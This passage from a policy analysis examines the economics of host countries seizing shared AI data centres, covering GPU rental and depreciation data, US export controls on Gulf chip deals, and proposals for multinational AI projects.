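Rents were rising within months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how demand from AI agents and openly available models used up spare capacity in early 2026, while expensive memory delayed new servers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by October, advertised rents were well above what customers paid.

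| Date | Type of H100 price | Dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Rental rate | over 8.00 | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | 4.77 | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | Spot | 3.60 | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | Spot | 2.75 | Zeoli |
| October 2026 | Transactions | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
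| October 2026 | Advertised | 3.53 | EconoTimes |

Spot prices are for immediate use and can differ from contract prices, so part of the apparent fall to $1.70 comes from the change of measure. The 38 per cent rise between October 2025 and March 2026 uses the same measure at both dates. The H100's rent fell from $8 to $2.75 in a little over three years, or about 28 per cent a year. The A100's fell more slowly, from $4.10 in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 six years later, or 18 per cent a year. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029.

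The shortage raised rents for only some old chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median advertised rents in October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so these figures show only whether rents rose or fell.

New chips still rent for far more than old ones. In September 2026, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, an H200 $4.56 and a Blackwell-generation B200 $6.75, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). By late November, the B200 was at $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 at $10.85 by another measure, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

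If Blackwell really is four to five times faster, the H100 at half the B200's rent was a bad deal for inference, and customers were paying it because they could not get enough Blackwell chips. For its work to cost the same, the H100 would have had to rent for between $1.35 and $1.69. Its rent could therefore fall by half once supply catches up, though it would still be well above Zeoli's running cost. (For some training work, SemiAnalysis considered the H100 the best value even at current prices.)

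A temporary shortage makes seizure slightly more tempting. If output in the chip example were worth 38 per cent more for one year, the minimum host share would rise from 27 to 30 per cent. The effect could be larger for a host that expected its partners to cut it off, because chips are worth most to buyers who can't get more. Between January and June 2026, smugglers' prices in China for US-restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*.

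High early rents also shorten the time the contributor is exposed. Zeoli followed an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, recovering its price in about 17 months. If later rents stay at $2.35 an hour, it will earn about $101,000 over six years, half of it in the first two. A host that seized the chip after two years would get the other half, but the contributor would already have recovered its money. A buyer who paid the same $40,000 and rented the chip out at $2.35 an hour from the start would need more than three years to do so.

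### Resale prices

There is less agreement about the price a host could get for seized chips. In late 2025 the analyst Gil Luria warned that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years, as SpaceDaily reported. But by July 2026, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the H100 had kept nearly 80 per cent of its original value after four years. Barkr's index of used GPUs, which compares each model with itself over time, rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, its highest level so far.

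The market for used chips is thin, though. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) found new 40-gigabyte A100s listed at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, while a Reddit commenter reported used cards selling for $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warned that such asking prices do not establish a general discount for used chips. A government trying to sell thousands of seized chips at once would be unlikely to get the highest of these prices.

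### From lifetime to the minimum host share

If a chip's value halves every T years, the fraction left after one year is 0.5^(1/T), so δ = 1 − 0.5^(1/T). Putting this into the formula for s*, with the host's β at 0.9, gives the minimum host share. In the last two columns, the fleet's price stays at 150 and its yearly output at 100.

| Value halves every | Depreciation rate (δ) | Minimum host share (s*) | Contributor's yearly cost | Largest share the contributor can give |
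|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 28% | 61 | 39% |
| 3 years | 21% | 35% | 48 | 52% |
| 5 years | 13% | 46% | 36 | 64% |

An agreement is possible in all three cases, because a contributor with less to replace can afford the larger share that longer-lasting chips require.

However, Nvidia could charge more for chips that lasted longer. Suppose the price rose until the contributor again needed 62 per cent of output, as it does at a depreciation rate of 30 per cent. The contributor could then give the host at most 38 per cent, however long the chips lasted. That would be enough if the chips' value halved every two or three years, but not if it halved every five. The cutoff is a halving time of about three and a half years, which is also how long the A100's rent has taken to halve.

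A useful life of three years is not the same as value that halves every three years, since the halving chip still has a quarter of its value after six. If a fleet instead works at full output for N years and then stops, a host that seizes it new needs a share of

s* = 1 − β^N.

With Kshirsagar's chip lifetime of one to three years, the host's minimum share is 10 to 27 per cent. With the cloud companies' five to six years, it is 41 to 47 per cent. The first range is below the contributor's limit of 38 per cent and the second is above it, so the accounting dispute over chip lifetimes can determine whether a self-enforcing agreement is possible. If the contributor replaces a sixth of a six-year fleet every year, the host can seize only chips of mixed ages, and its minimum share falls from 47 to 30 per cent, which is below the contributor's limit.

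The right depreciation rate also depends on what the host wants the chips for. The next table applies the evidence on failures, rents and new generations to four kinds of host.

| What the host does with seized chips | Assumption | Minimum host share |
|---|---|---|
| Competes with owners of the newest chips | New chips are 4 to 5 times better every two years | 17–18% |
| Does its own work but can repair nothing | 2 to 5 per cent of the hardware fails each month | 19–34% |
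| Rents them out | Rents fall by 18 per cent a year, as the A100's did | 38% |
| Does its own work and can make repairs | Full output for eight years, then nothing | 57% |

A contributor that can give at most 38 per cent is fairly safe with a host that wants to be at the frontier or cannot maintain the machines. It can only just satisfy a host that wants rental income, and it cannot satisfy one that has good engineers and plenty of ordinary work for the chips. The eight years in the last row are a guess based on how long cloud companies kept earlier chips. If repairs held losses indefinitely to 0.82 per cent a year, the rate at which Delta replaced its H100s, the minimum would be 93 per cent, and the fleet would be even more tempting to seize than the mine that lost 5 per cent a year.

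Resale prices would do little to narrow the estimate of the minimum host share. Luria's warning implies a share of 17 to 23 per cent, while an H100 that keeps 80 per cent of its value for four years implies 67 per cent.

The industry's actual margins may be thinner than those in the chip example. An analysis by Azeem Azhar, cited by Blockworks, put revenue from AI computing outside China at $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and depreciation at $21 billion. That leaves 16 per cent of revenue for lenders, investors and any host, less than the minimum host share at every lifetime in the first table. The comparison may be too harsh, because a fast-growing fleet always includes new chips that have not yet earned much.

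### Why an old chip can do more each year

Rent is what an hour of a chip's time is worth to someone who could use a different chip instead. It is a poor measure of how much the chip can do in that hour. Even as its rent falls, a chip can do more, because programmers find ways to get the same answer with fewer calculations and developers train small models that match larger, older ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that better software doubled the work an A100 could do in an hour between 2020 and 2026. Its rent fell by about two-thirds over those years, so the price of each unit of work would have fallen by about 84 per cent. An owner who rented the chip out would have lost two-thirds of the income from it, while a ministry that used the chip itself would have been getting twice as much work done.

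The companies that sell chips and computing time emphasise this effect. Nvidia argued in August 2026 that each generation of its software improves the performance of chips already in place, and that the A100's economic life was stretching "toward a decade", but gave no figure for the improvement. Rajgopal reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also said that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Both companies have an interest in long lifetimes. Open models, which anyone can download, provide simpler evidence. A host with H100s from 2022 can run open models released in 2026, which are far better than anything available when the chips were new.

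But old chips do not get the full benefit. According to SemiAnalysis, the largest mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, run best on Nvidia's newest systems, which link dozens of chips to work as one. As developers design models for these systems, a host with older chips may have to use smaller models or accept slower performance.

Better software also improves the chips in a continuing partnership, so it does not necessarily make seizure more attractive. If software raised the output of every chip by 5 per cent a year, the minimum host share at a depreciation rate of 30 per cent would fall from 27 to 16 per cent. The partnership's output would keep growing, while the seized fleet's output would still fall by more than a quarter each year.

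That reasoning assumes the host always wants more computing. Suppose instead that it has a fixed amount of work, such as translating court records, and that 5 per cent of its seized chips fail each year. Software that improved by just over 5 per cent a year would let the remaining chips finish all the work. New deliveries would then be worth nothing to the host, and no share below 100 per cent would match what it could get by seizing the fleet. A government would still need new deliveries if it kept finding new uses for AI or had to keep up with a rival that did.

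## Whether suppliers can stop deliveries and hosts can replace them

The host's need for new chips and models protects a contributor only if a seizure would cut the host off from them. The contributor or its government must be able and willing to stop deliveries, and the host must be unable to get equivalent supplies elsewhere. American policy in 2025 and 2026 offers evidence on both conditions, mainly from the chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

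### How much replacement supply is enough

In the chip example, seizure is worth 270 to a host that cannot buy replacement chips, and 550 to one that can buy all it needs at the normal price of 45 a year. The table also covers cases in between.

| Replacement chips the host can buy after a seizure | Value of seizure | Minimum host share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 27% |
| A fifth of what it needs, at the normal price | 326 | 33% |
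| Two-fifths of what it needs, at the normal price | 382 | 38% |
| All of them, at one and a half times the price | 325 | 33% |
| All of them, at the normal price | 550 | 55% |

The contributor in this example can give the host at most 38 per cent. A host that could replace more than about two-fifths of its normal deliveries would therefore do better to seize the fleet. If substitutes cost less than about 1.4 times as much for the same work, the host still gains more from seizure than from the contributor's best offer. Above about 1.6 times, the host would do better to buy no substitutes and let the fleet run down.

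Doubt about whether the supplier would stop deliveries has the same effect as a partial substitute. If the host thinks there is a 40 per cent chance it could keep buying chips as before, seizure is again worth about 380. The threat deters seizure only if the host thinks a lasting cut-off is at least 60 per cent likely.

### A company's threat and a government's

A company that loses a data centre can refuse to send any more of its own chips, but it cannot stop Nvidia from selling chips to the host or a competitor from moving into the building. Nvidia would lose sales if it refused to supply the host because of a wrong done to another company.

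A government can stop deliveries from all its country's suppliers at once. American export rules cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so a customer that Washington refuses cannot simply switch to another American supplier. Private contributors in the Gulf therefore rely on a threat that only Washington can carry out, and Washington has to weigh their losses against everything else it wants from the host.

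### The Gulf agreements

When President Trump announced the agreements in May 2025, American companies needed government approval for every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The reported terms gave the UAE a quota of 500,000 chips a year and gave Saudi Arabia about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with an order for 18,000 chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that only the United States could supply such chips at scale, so it could demand something in return for continued access, such as that Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones.

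The chips came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* left it unclear whether the two companies had to share a limit of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that each could buy that many. That was about a third of what G42 had wanted for one year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. By July 2026, according to Just Security, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

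Some of the delay was deliberate pressure. The US Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until the UAE kept its promises to invest in the United States, and G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei may also have worried officials. But part of the delay came from infighting in Washington, which the UAE could do little to resolve by cooperating.

An earlier deal suggests that the prospect of American technology can get the UAE to rearrange its Chinese investments without giving them up. In 2024 G42 divested from Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which helped clear the way for a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. According to Lawfare, however, the stakes ended up in another investment fund controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42.

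### What Washington kept after July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, moved the UAE into its most favoured group of countries. It published the text four days later in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Suppliers still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the buyer is on an approved list. Press coverage described the chips as now licence-free, but *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that the rule mostly widens access to exceptions.

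| Buyer in the UAE | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | No, but the approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Emirati AI investor | Yes, though BIS intends to look favourably on applications |
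| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list |

The expiry date gives Washington a good deal of power over G42. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. If it has not done so by 6 April, it must apply to stay on the list. G42 loses its exemption if BIS does nothing, whereas cutting off a customer usually takes a decision that someone has to defend.

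Washington also kept its controls on particular uses and users, in part 744 of the export rules, and BIS wrote that being on the approved list does not override them. Under part 744, BIS can impose a licence requirement on a supplier immediately by letter, and it has blocked chip sales to China this way. BIS could also change the UAE rule as quickly as it made it, since it had no legal duty to invite comments or delay the rule's start.

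Washington kept more legal control than Just Security suggested when it concluded that the administration had handed away control over computing power, one of the United States' most valuable assets. But Washington did give up a convenient way of using that control. When each shipment to G42 needed a licence, officials could respond to a small breach by delaying a few thousand chips or adding a condition. Now they would have to remove G42 from the list or single it out by letter, which is a much bigger step against a close partner.

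BIS tightened the rules again in November, saying it wanted to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November suppliers anywhere in the world have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The control is in part 744, so it should apply to G42 as well.

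Under the November rule, data centres already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington is using its control over future chip deliveries to influence what operators do with the chips they already have. A contributor would hope to influence a host in the same way.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The exemption helps protect American companies there from seizure. If Malaysia seized an American company's data centre, the new operator would not be American, so its suppliers would need licences for the next chips. In the UAE, government agencies are approved buyers, so they would keep receiving chips without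 a licence after a seizure until the US government intervened.

### How far American control reaches elsewhere

Data on 775 data centre projects give a rough idea of American influence in other countries. Richardson and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for projects in all 193 countries on their list, checked the results by hand, and found projects in 123. Chip counts were public for few of the projects, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power. The projects were worth $360 billion in total.

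Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of that value, compared with the American companies' 48 per cent. Leaving out the 36 per cent with no known operator raises the American share to about 75 per cent. Richardson and colleagues then added an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. On that basis, American law could reach the operators of

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 76 per cent

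of world capacity. For AI projects the figure is 80 per cent.

American chips are more widespread than American operators. Every AI project whose GPUs are known used American designs, including projects with no visible American partner. Chinese projects are probably under-represented, though.

These figures describe data centres whose operators still control them. Washington can order an American operator to close a customer's account or hand over records. After a host seizes a data centre, the operator no longer controls it, and Washington can stop only what the company still supplies from outside, such as software updates, engineers and new chips. The 76 per cent is therefore a better measure of American influence over customers than over a host that has seized a data centre.

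Washington has also been reluctant to interfere with installed chips. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) said that genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing these chips if they otherwise complied with the rules. A host that lost its supply of new chips would notice little at first. In the example, its fleet would produce 100 in the first year, 70 in the second and 49 in the third.

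### The interruption of June 2026

A supplier can withdraw a model much faster than it can weaken a host by withholding chips. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

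The government was worried about hacking. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic said that it had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

On 26 June, Commerce allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. On 1 July, after 19 days, Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable with tighter safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

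According to the Harvard Law Review, the order was a letter under part 744, which also still applies to approved buyers in the UAE. Its legal basis is uncertain because a company may not be "exporting" anything when someone abroad sends a question to a model on an American server. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

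In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) caution countries without frontier developers of their own that the American government can withdraw a model at any time, usually leaving customers with no claim under their contracts. The government published no criteria for its order and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski expect other companies to face similar orders, because leading developers have reportedly given the government a say over who may use their most advanced systems.

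For a contributor, this episode is good evidence that Washington *can* cut off a host, at least if the model runs on the developer's own machines. A host with a readable copy of the weights could have kept using the model. The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington would keep the host cut off. Rozenshtein noted that both sides wanted a quick settlement, in the government's case because a long ban might shake confidence in American AI. In the earlier chip example, the supplier had to stay away for about twelve years to deter a seizure.

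The foreign users had also done nothing to provoke the order, and a threat restrains a host only if good behaviour keeps supplies coming. Nineteen days is about 5 per cent of a year's service, so most customers probably lost little, but they now have reason to expect further interruptions they cannot prevent. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that countries might turn to Chinese AI. CEPA, a Washington research institute, thought European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic" suppliers, though it is unclear how many have switched.

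Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to make even close allies of the United States pay for an alternative. The United States long kept the civilian signal deliberately inaccurate, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China all spent heavily on their own navigation satellites. For AI, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper precautions, including guarantees of access, shared regional computing power and open-weight models. All of these would also make a host less afraid of being cut off after a seizure.

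### Chinese chips and smuggled chips

Creating a rival to Nvidia is harder than launching satellites, so a host that lost American chips would probably look to China first. Just Security cited reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and would make about 300,000 in 2025, along with 100,000 of the newer 910C. All of these chips were less advanced than Nvidia's latest, and China probably needed more chips than SMIC could make. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000.

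Whether quantities like these are enough depends on the size of the host's fleet. The full Abu Dhabi campus would need about 750,000 replacement chips a year. The agreement in the example fails at roughly two-fifths of that, or 300,000 chips, which is three-quarters of the number of Huawei chips forecast for 2025. The campus would actually need more than 300,000 Huawei chips, because each does less work than the chip it replaces. These forecasts date from spring 2025, and Chinese output has probably grown since, but even if it had tripled, this one customer would need at least a quarter of it.

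A smaller host could manage much more easily. A fleet of 35,000 chips, the number approved for G42 in November 2025, needs 10,500 replacements a year. Two-fifths of that is 4,200, not much more than the Malaysian order, although a host would again need extra Huawei chips to do the same work. The threat to stop supply therefore likely protects the largest projects best and gets stronger as a host's fleet grows.

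American policy could also free some Chinese chips for export. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption that the United States would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China with case-by-case review. Each H200 that a Chinese company buys could leave a Huawei chip for another buyer.

Smugglers are another possible source. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market that is growing faster than the authorities trying to contain it. The most scrutinized case involves the Chinese company Megaspeed. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), one of its executives reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. At the $40,000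 Zeoli used for an H100, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. The real number may be lower because newer chips cost more, and nobody has shown how many were diverted.

These deals suggest that a middleman can handle very large orders while the manufacturer still believes, or chooses to believe, that the sale is legal. A country that had just seized an American data centre would find it harder to buy this way, because every supplier would be watching for orders placed on its behalf. It would also have to pay the smugglers' premium, and in the chip example, a host paying twice the normal price would do better to buy nothing.

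The Gulf states have kept some alternatives open. Lawfare reported in 2025 that the UAE's TAMM government services platform ran on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral. These ties would not supply hundreds of thousands of chips, but they would make it easier to keep public services running during a dispute. The Chinese ties would also create a new dependence, since Beijing could restrict its companies' exports just as Washington does.

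Engineers may be harder to replace than chips for ordinary work. A workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with over 50 per cent in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. Many of the UAE's specialists could leave after a seizure if they thought their jobs or safety were at risk, which would harm the host even without an order from Washington.

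### Why Washington might not carry out the threat

Stopping deliveries costs the supplier money. At $40,000 a chip, the UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would be worth about $20 billion. Nvidia would lose much of that revenue in a glut, but during a shortage like the one in 2026 it could sell most of the chips to customers already waiting for them. The threat is therefore most believable when chips are scarce, but that is also when a seized fleet is worth most.

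American officials may be reluctant to stop deliveries even if the host has no real alternative. Just Security reported that officials close to the technology industry tended to believe that China was ready to supply anyone Washington refused. Even if they overestimate Chinese output, they may give way to a host that threatens to buy from Huawei. The host can make that threat more convincing by placing a small order for Chinese chips.

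The UAE is also an important partner in the war with Iran. In explaining its July rule, BIS mentioned the UAE's help during the American military operation, its status as a Major Defense Partner and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. A ban on chip sales could put all of that at risk. Just Security noted that the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency business founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. The article did not claim that this caused the change in policy, but a host might well expect such ties to make a cut-off less likely.

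The threat to stop deliveries is weakest against small demands. If the UAE seized a whole campus, American companies would probably join in calling for a ban on deliveries, and Washington would find it hard to do nothing. If the UAE only told the American operators to reserve a tenth of their computing time for Emirati ministries, a ban would deprive Nvidia of sales and the operators of replacement chips in order to recover that tenth. The companies might ask Washington not to act.

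## When several members share the investment

In a joint project, members may hesitate to act against a host that has taken something from only one of them. The injured member will stop sending chips, but the others still have machines on the site that earn them money, and the host can pay them to supply the missing chips.

### Who fills the gap

In the chip example, suppose five members each supply a fifth of the chips, and the host takes 35 per cent of the output, worth 350. If the host seizes one member's chips and only that member stops supplying, the host still gets its share of what the other four members' chips produce, worth 280. It also gets everything the seized chips produce as they run down, worth 54. The total is 334, so the host is 16 worse off than if it had not seized the chips.

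The result changes if the other members send some of the chips that the injured member would have sent. The table assumes that they do so on the usual terms, with the host receiving 35 per cent of the output. Its last column shows the share at which the host would be indifferent between seizing one member's chips and honouring the agreement.

| Part of the missing chips that others replace | Value to the host of seizing one member's chips | Minimum host share |
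|---|---|---|
| None | 334 | 27% |
| A quarter | 347 | 33% |
| Half | 360 | 43% |
| All | 385 | 100% |

The host gains from the seizure if the other members replace more than about 31 per cent of the missing chips. They could offer the host a larger share in advance, but even 38 per cent, the most they can offer, is too little if they would replace more than about 40 per cent of the chips.

The host can also make replacement attractive by taking a smaller share. On the usual terms, a member's profit is only about 3 of every 100 its chips produce. If the host cut its share of what the replacement chips produce to its minimum of 27 per cent, the member's profit would rise to 11 of every 100. If the others replaced everything on those terms, the host would still end up with about 373.

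Under collective suspension, all five members stop deliveries after the host seizes equipment from any one of them. The host then has nobody to make this offer to, so its best choice is to seize the whole fleet and run it down. That brings in 270, which is 80 less than it would get by honouring the agreement. The host would lose only a fifth as much if the injured member alone withdrew.

### How merchants held an embargo together

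Medieval merchants faced the same problem with foreign rulers, who could rob one trader and stay on good terms with the rest. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds arose partly to solve it. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a book chapter that sets out the theory at length, explains why one victim's refusal to return was too weak a threat. Once trade had grown to its most profitable level, the future taxes from one more merchant were worth almost nothing to the ruler, and less than the goods in that merchant's warehouse.

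The five-member example leaves out this effect because it treats every fifth of the chips as equally useful. A host with plenty of computing power would give up only the least useful fifth of its future supply, and could sell the seized chips at the market price.

An embargo by all the merchants was a stronger threat, but it tempted individual merchants to break it. As trade shrank, each remaining merchant became more valuable to the ruler, who then had good reason to treat embargo-breakers well. The guilds needed a way to stop their members from trading with the ruler during an embargo.

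The German merchants in Bruges took decades to find a way to make all German traders observe an embargo. In 1280 they and most of the city's other foreign traders moved their business to Aardenburg, and after two years Bruges agreed to new terms. The city kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans, whose local office had authority only over merchants who were in Bruges, so other Germans could arrive during an embargo and trade.

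The German towns then began to punish towns that did not go along with an embargo. When Bremen refused to join one against Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German trading offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans held an embargo against Bruges without help from other nations, and it worked. During another embargo against Bruges in 1358, Cologne turned down the city's offer of special privileges because any town that disobeyed faced permanent exclusion from the Hansa, the league of German trading towns.

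von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of this explanation. In their model, guilds had to limit their membership to sustain efficient trade, but did not need to punish members for breaking an embargo. An AI project that followed Greif and colleagues would write penalties for members who fill a victim's place. One that followed von der Fehr and Harbord would worry more about how many suppliers it admitted. Neither remedy binds a chip supplier outside the project.

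Modern governments and companies have often failed to act together in this way. *Chile*, a collection of articles about the Allende years, describes a meeting at which the US secretary of state asked American companies about an embargo on spare parts for Chile. The companies were divided, and Ford's representative said Ford would keep supplying parts to buyers with sound bank credit. In 1972 Iraq nationalised a Western consortium's oil and offered it at a discount. According to press reports collected in Moran's *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973), Japan declined to buy the oil until there was a settlement, while France made a separate ten-year deal.

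The American copper company Kennecott tried to ensure that a seizure would hurt many parties at once, so that it would not have to rely on solidarity. It sold 51 per cent of its El Teniente mine to the Chilean state in the 1960s and paid for an expansion largely with other people's money. According to *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), a blog's retelling of the deal, an American government bank lent $110 million, and European and Japanese institutions put up $45 million against future copper sales. An executive said that nobody could then expropriate the mine without upsetting "customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

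Kennecott's partners did not prevent Chile from nationalising the mine in 1971, but they did help protect the company's money. Kennecott had taken about $115 million in profits since 1964 and left with at least $93 million in compensation, on an investment with an initial net worth of $69 million. Moran adds that the company had planned for a moderate president, whom foreign pressure might sway, and had not foreseen how popular nationalisation would become.

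### What four proposals provide

Several authors have published plans for a shared AI project. Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, while Bostrom would let investors around the world buy shares in a private AGI company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have skilled researchers and some computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone.

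| Proposal | Where the machines stand | Contributions in stages | Protection against seizure by the host | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Some shares sold in stages | Kill switches and split model weights | None |
| Belfield | United States | New chips every one to two years | None | Members may withdraw, on unstated terms |
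| Abecassis and colleagues | A few core sites | No schedule | None | None |
| Bostrom | Several countries, as far as security allows | None for chips | Remote switches, treaties and influential shareholders | Investors hold tradable shares |

In the chip example, if half the fleet is abroad and the host loses access to it after a seizure, the host gains 135 instead of 270, and its minimum share falls from 27 to about 14 per cent. The split also helps against a host that hopes to become self-sufficient. If such a host had a 35 per cent share and could not expand its half of the fleet, it would need a 59 per cent chance of success for seizure to be worthwhile, up from 11 per cent.

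Forethought's draft treaty would allow a single founding member to host all of the other half. That country would also need about 14 per cent of the output to have no reason to seize its half, but the eight founding members other than the United States would together own only 15 per cent of the project. Dividing the second half among several countries would therefore be safer. Bostrom sees an advantage in foreign sites because, if the United States broke its promises, other governments could seize the company's assets on their own soil as a last resort.

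Belfield prefers to keep the machines together in the United States, guarded by its security agencies. He argues that dispersed clusters cost more, leak secrets more easily and make it harder to show rivals that nobody is running a secret training project. He cites an experiment in which training across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. The model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so this is a rough guide to the slowdown a frontier project would face. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about linking data centres across borders, though they too expect concentrated computing to perform somewhat better.

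Abecassis and colleagues warn that a partnership that rents computing power from outsiders could lose access in a geopolitical dispute, so they want to avoid using machines in non-members' territory. But their blueprint calls for fewer core sites than there are members, so most members would depend on machines in a partner's territory, and the blueprint has no rule for a host that cuts its partners off.

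Forethought's proposal has the most explicit rules, but they let the host, the United States, veto its own punishment. Votes are proportional to ownership, and the United States would own 52 per cent. Enforcing the project's agreements takes two-thirds of the votes, so the other members could not do it without US support. Declaring that a country is no longer "in good standing", which would shut it out of AI-related trade, also takes two-thirds.

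The members could still use the kill switches. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding member access to them, but doesn't say whether one country could act alone. If one could, a member such as New Zealand could halt the whole project to win a dispute. Under Bostrom's proposal, a group of countries would regularly send coded signals to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. He suggests letting any two-thirds of the countries stop the machines, so that no single country could.

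Belfield's proposal comes closest to staged supply. Members would decide every one to two years whether to pay for the next generation of chips, as the members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, have done with successive particle accelerators. He says this would let them build trust without a huge first payment. It would also give them regular chances to withhold funding from a host that had mistreated one of them, provided they acted together.

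The right to leave may be worth little once a project has succeeded. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would promise not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project, so a country that left might have no programme of its own to return to. The treaty is also temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and by then the United States might no longer need their help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related worry, that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

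In the two American-led plans, the host is also home to Nvidia, so the allies could not suspend supply by withholding their own chips. They could withhold equipment and materials for making chips, such as the Netherlands' lithography machines. Existing chip factories could run for some time without new machines, so this threat would work slowly. Forethought also leaves Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, out of the founding members to encourage China to join. A duty that bound only the founders would therefore not apply to TSMC, the most important manufacturer.

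Abecassis and colleagues assume that the bridge powers will still have access to American chips, so a member that hosted the project and seized it could keep buying chips unless the US government objected. The other members could withhold their money and researchers, but they couldn't cut off the host's supply of chips.

### Safeguards and what they cost

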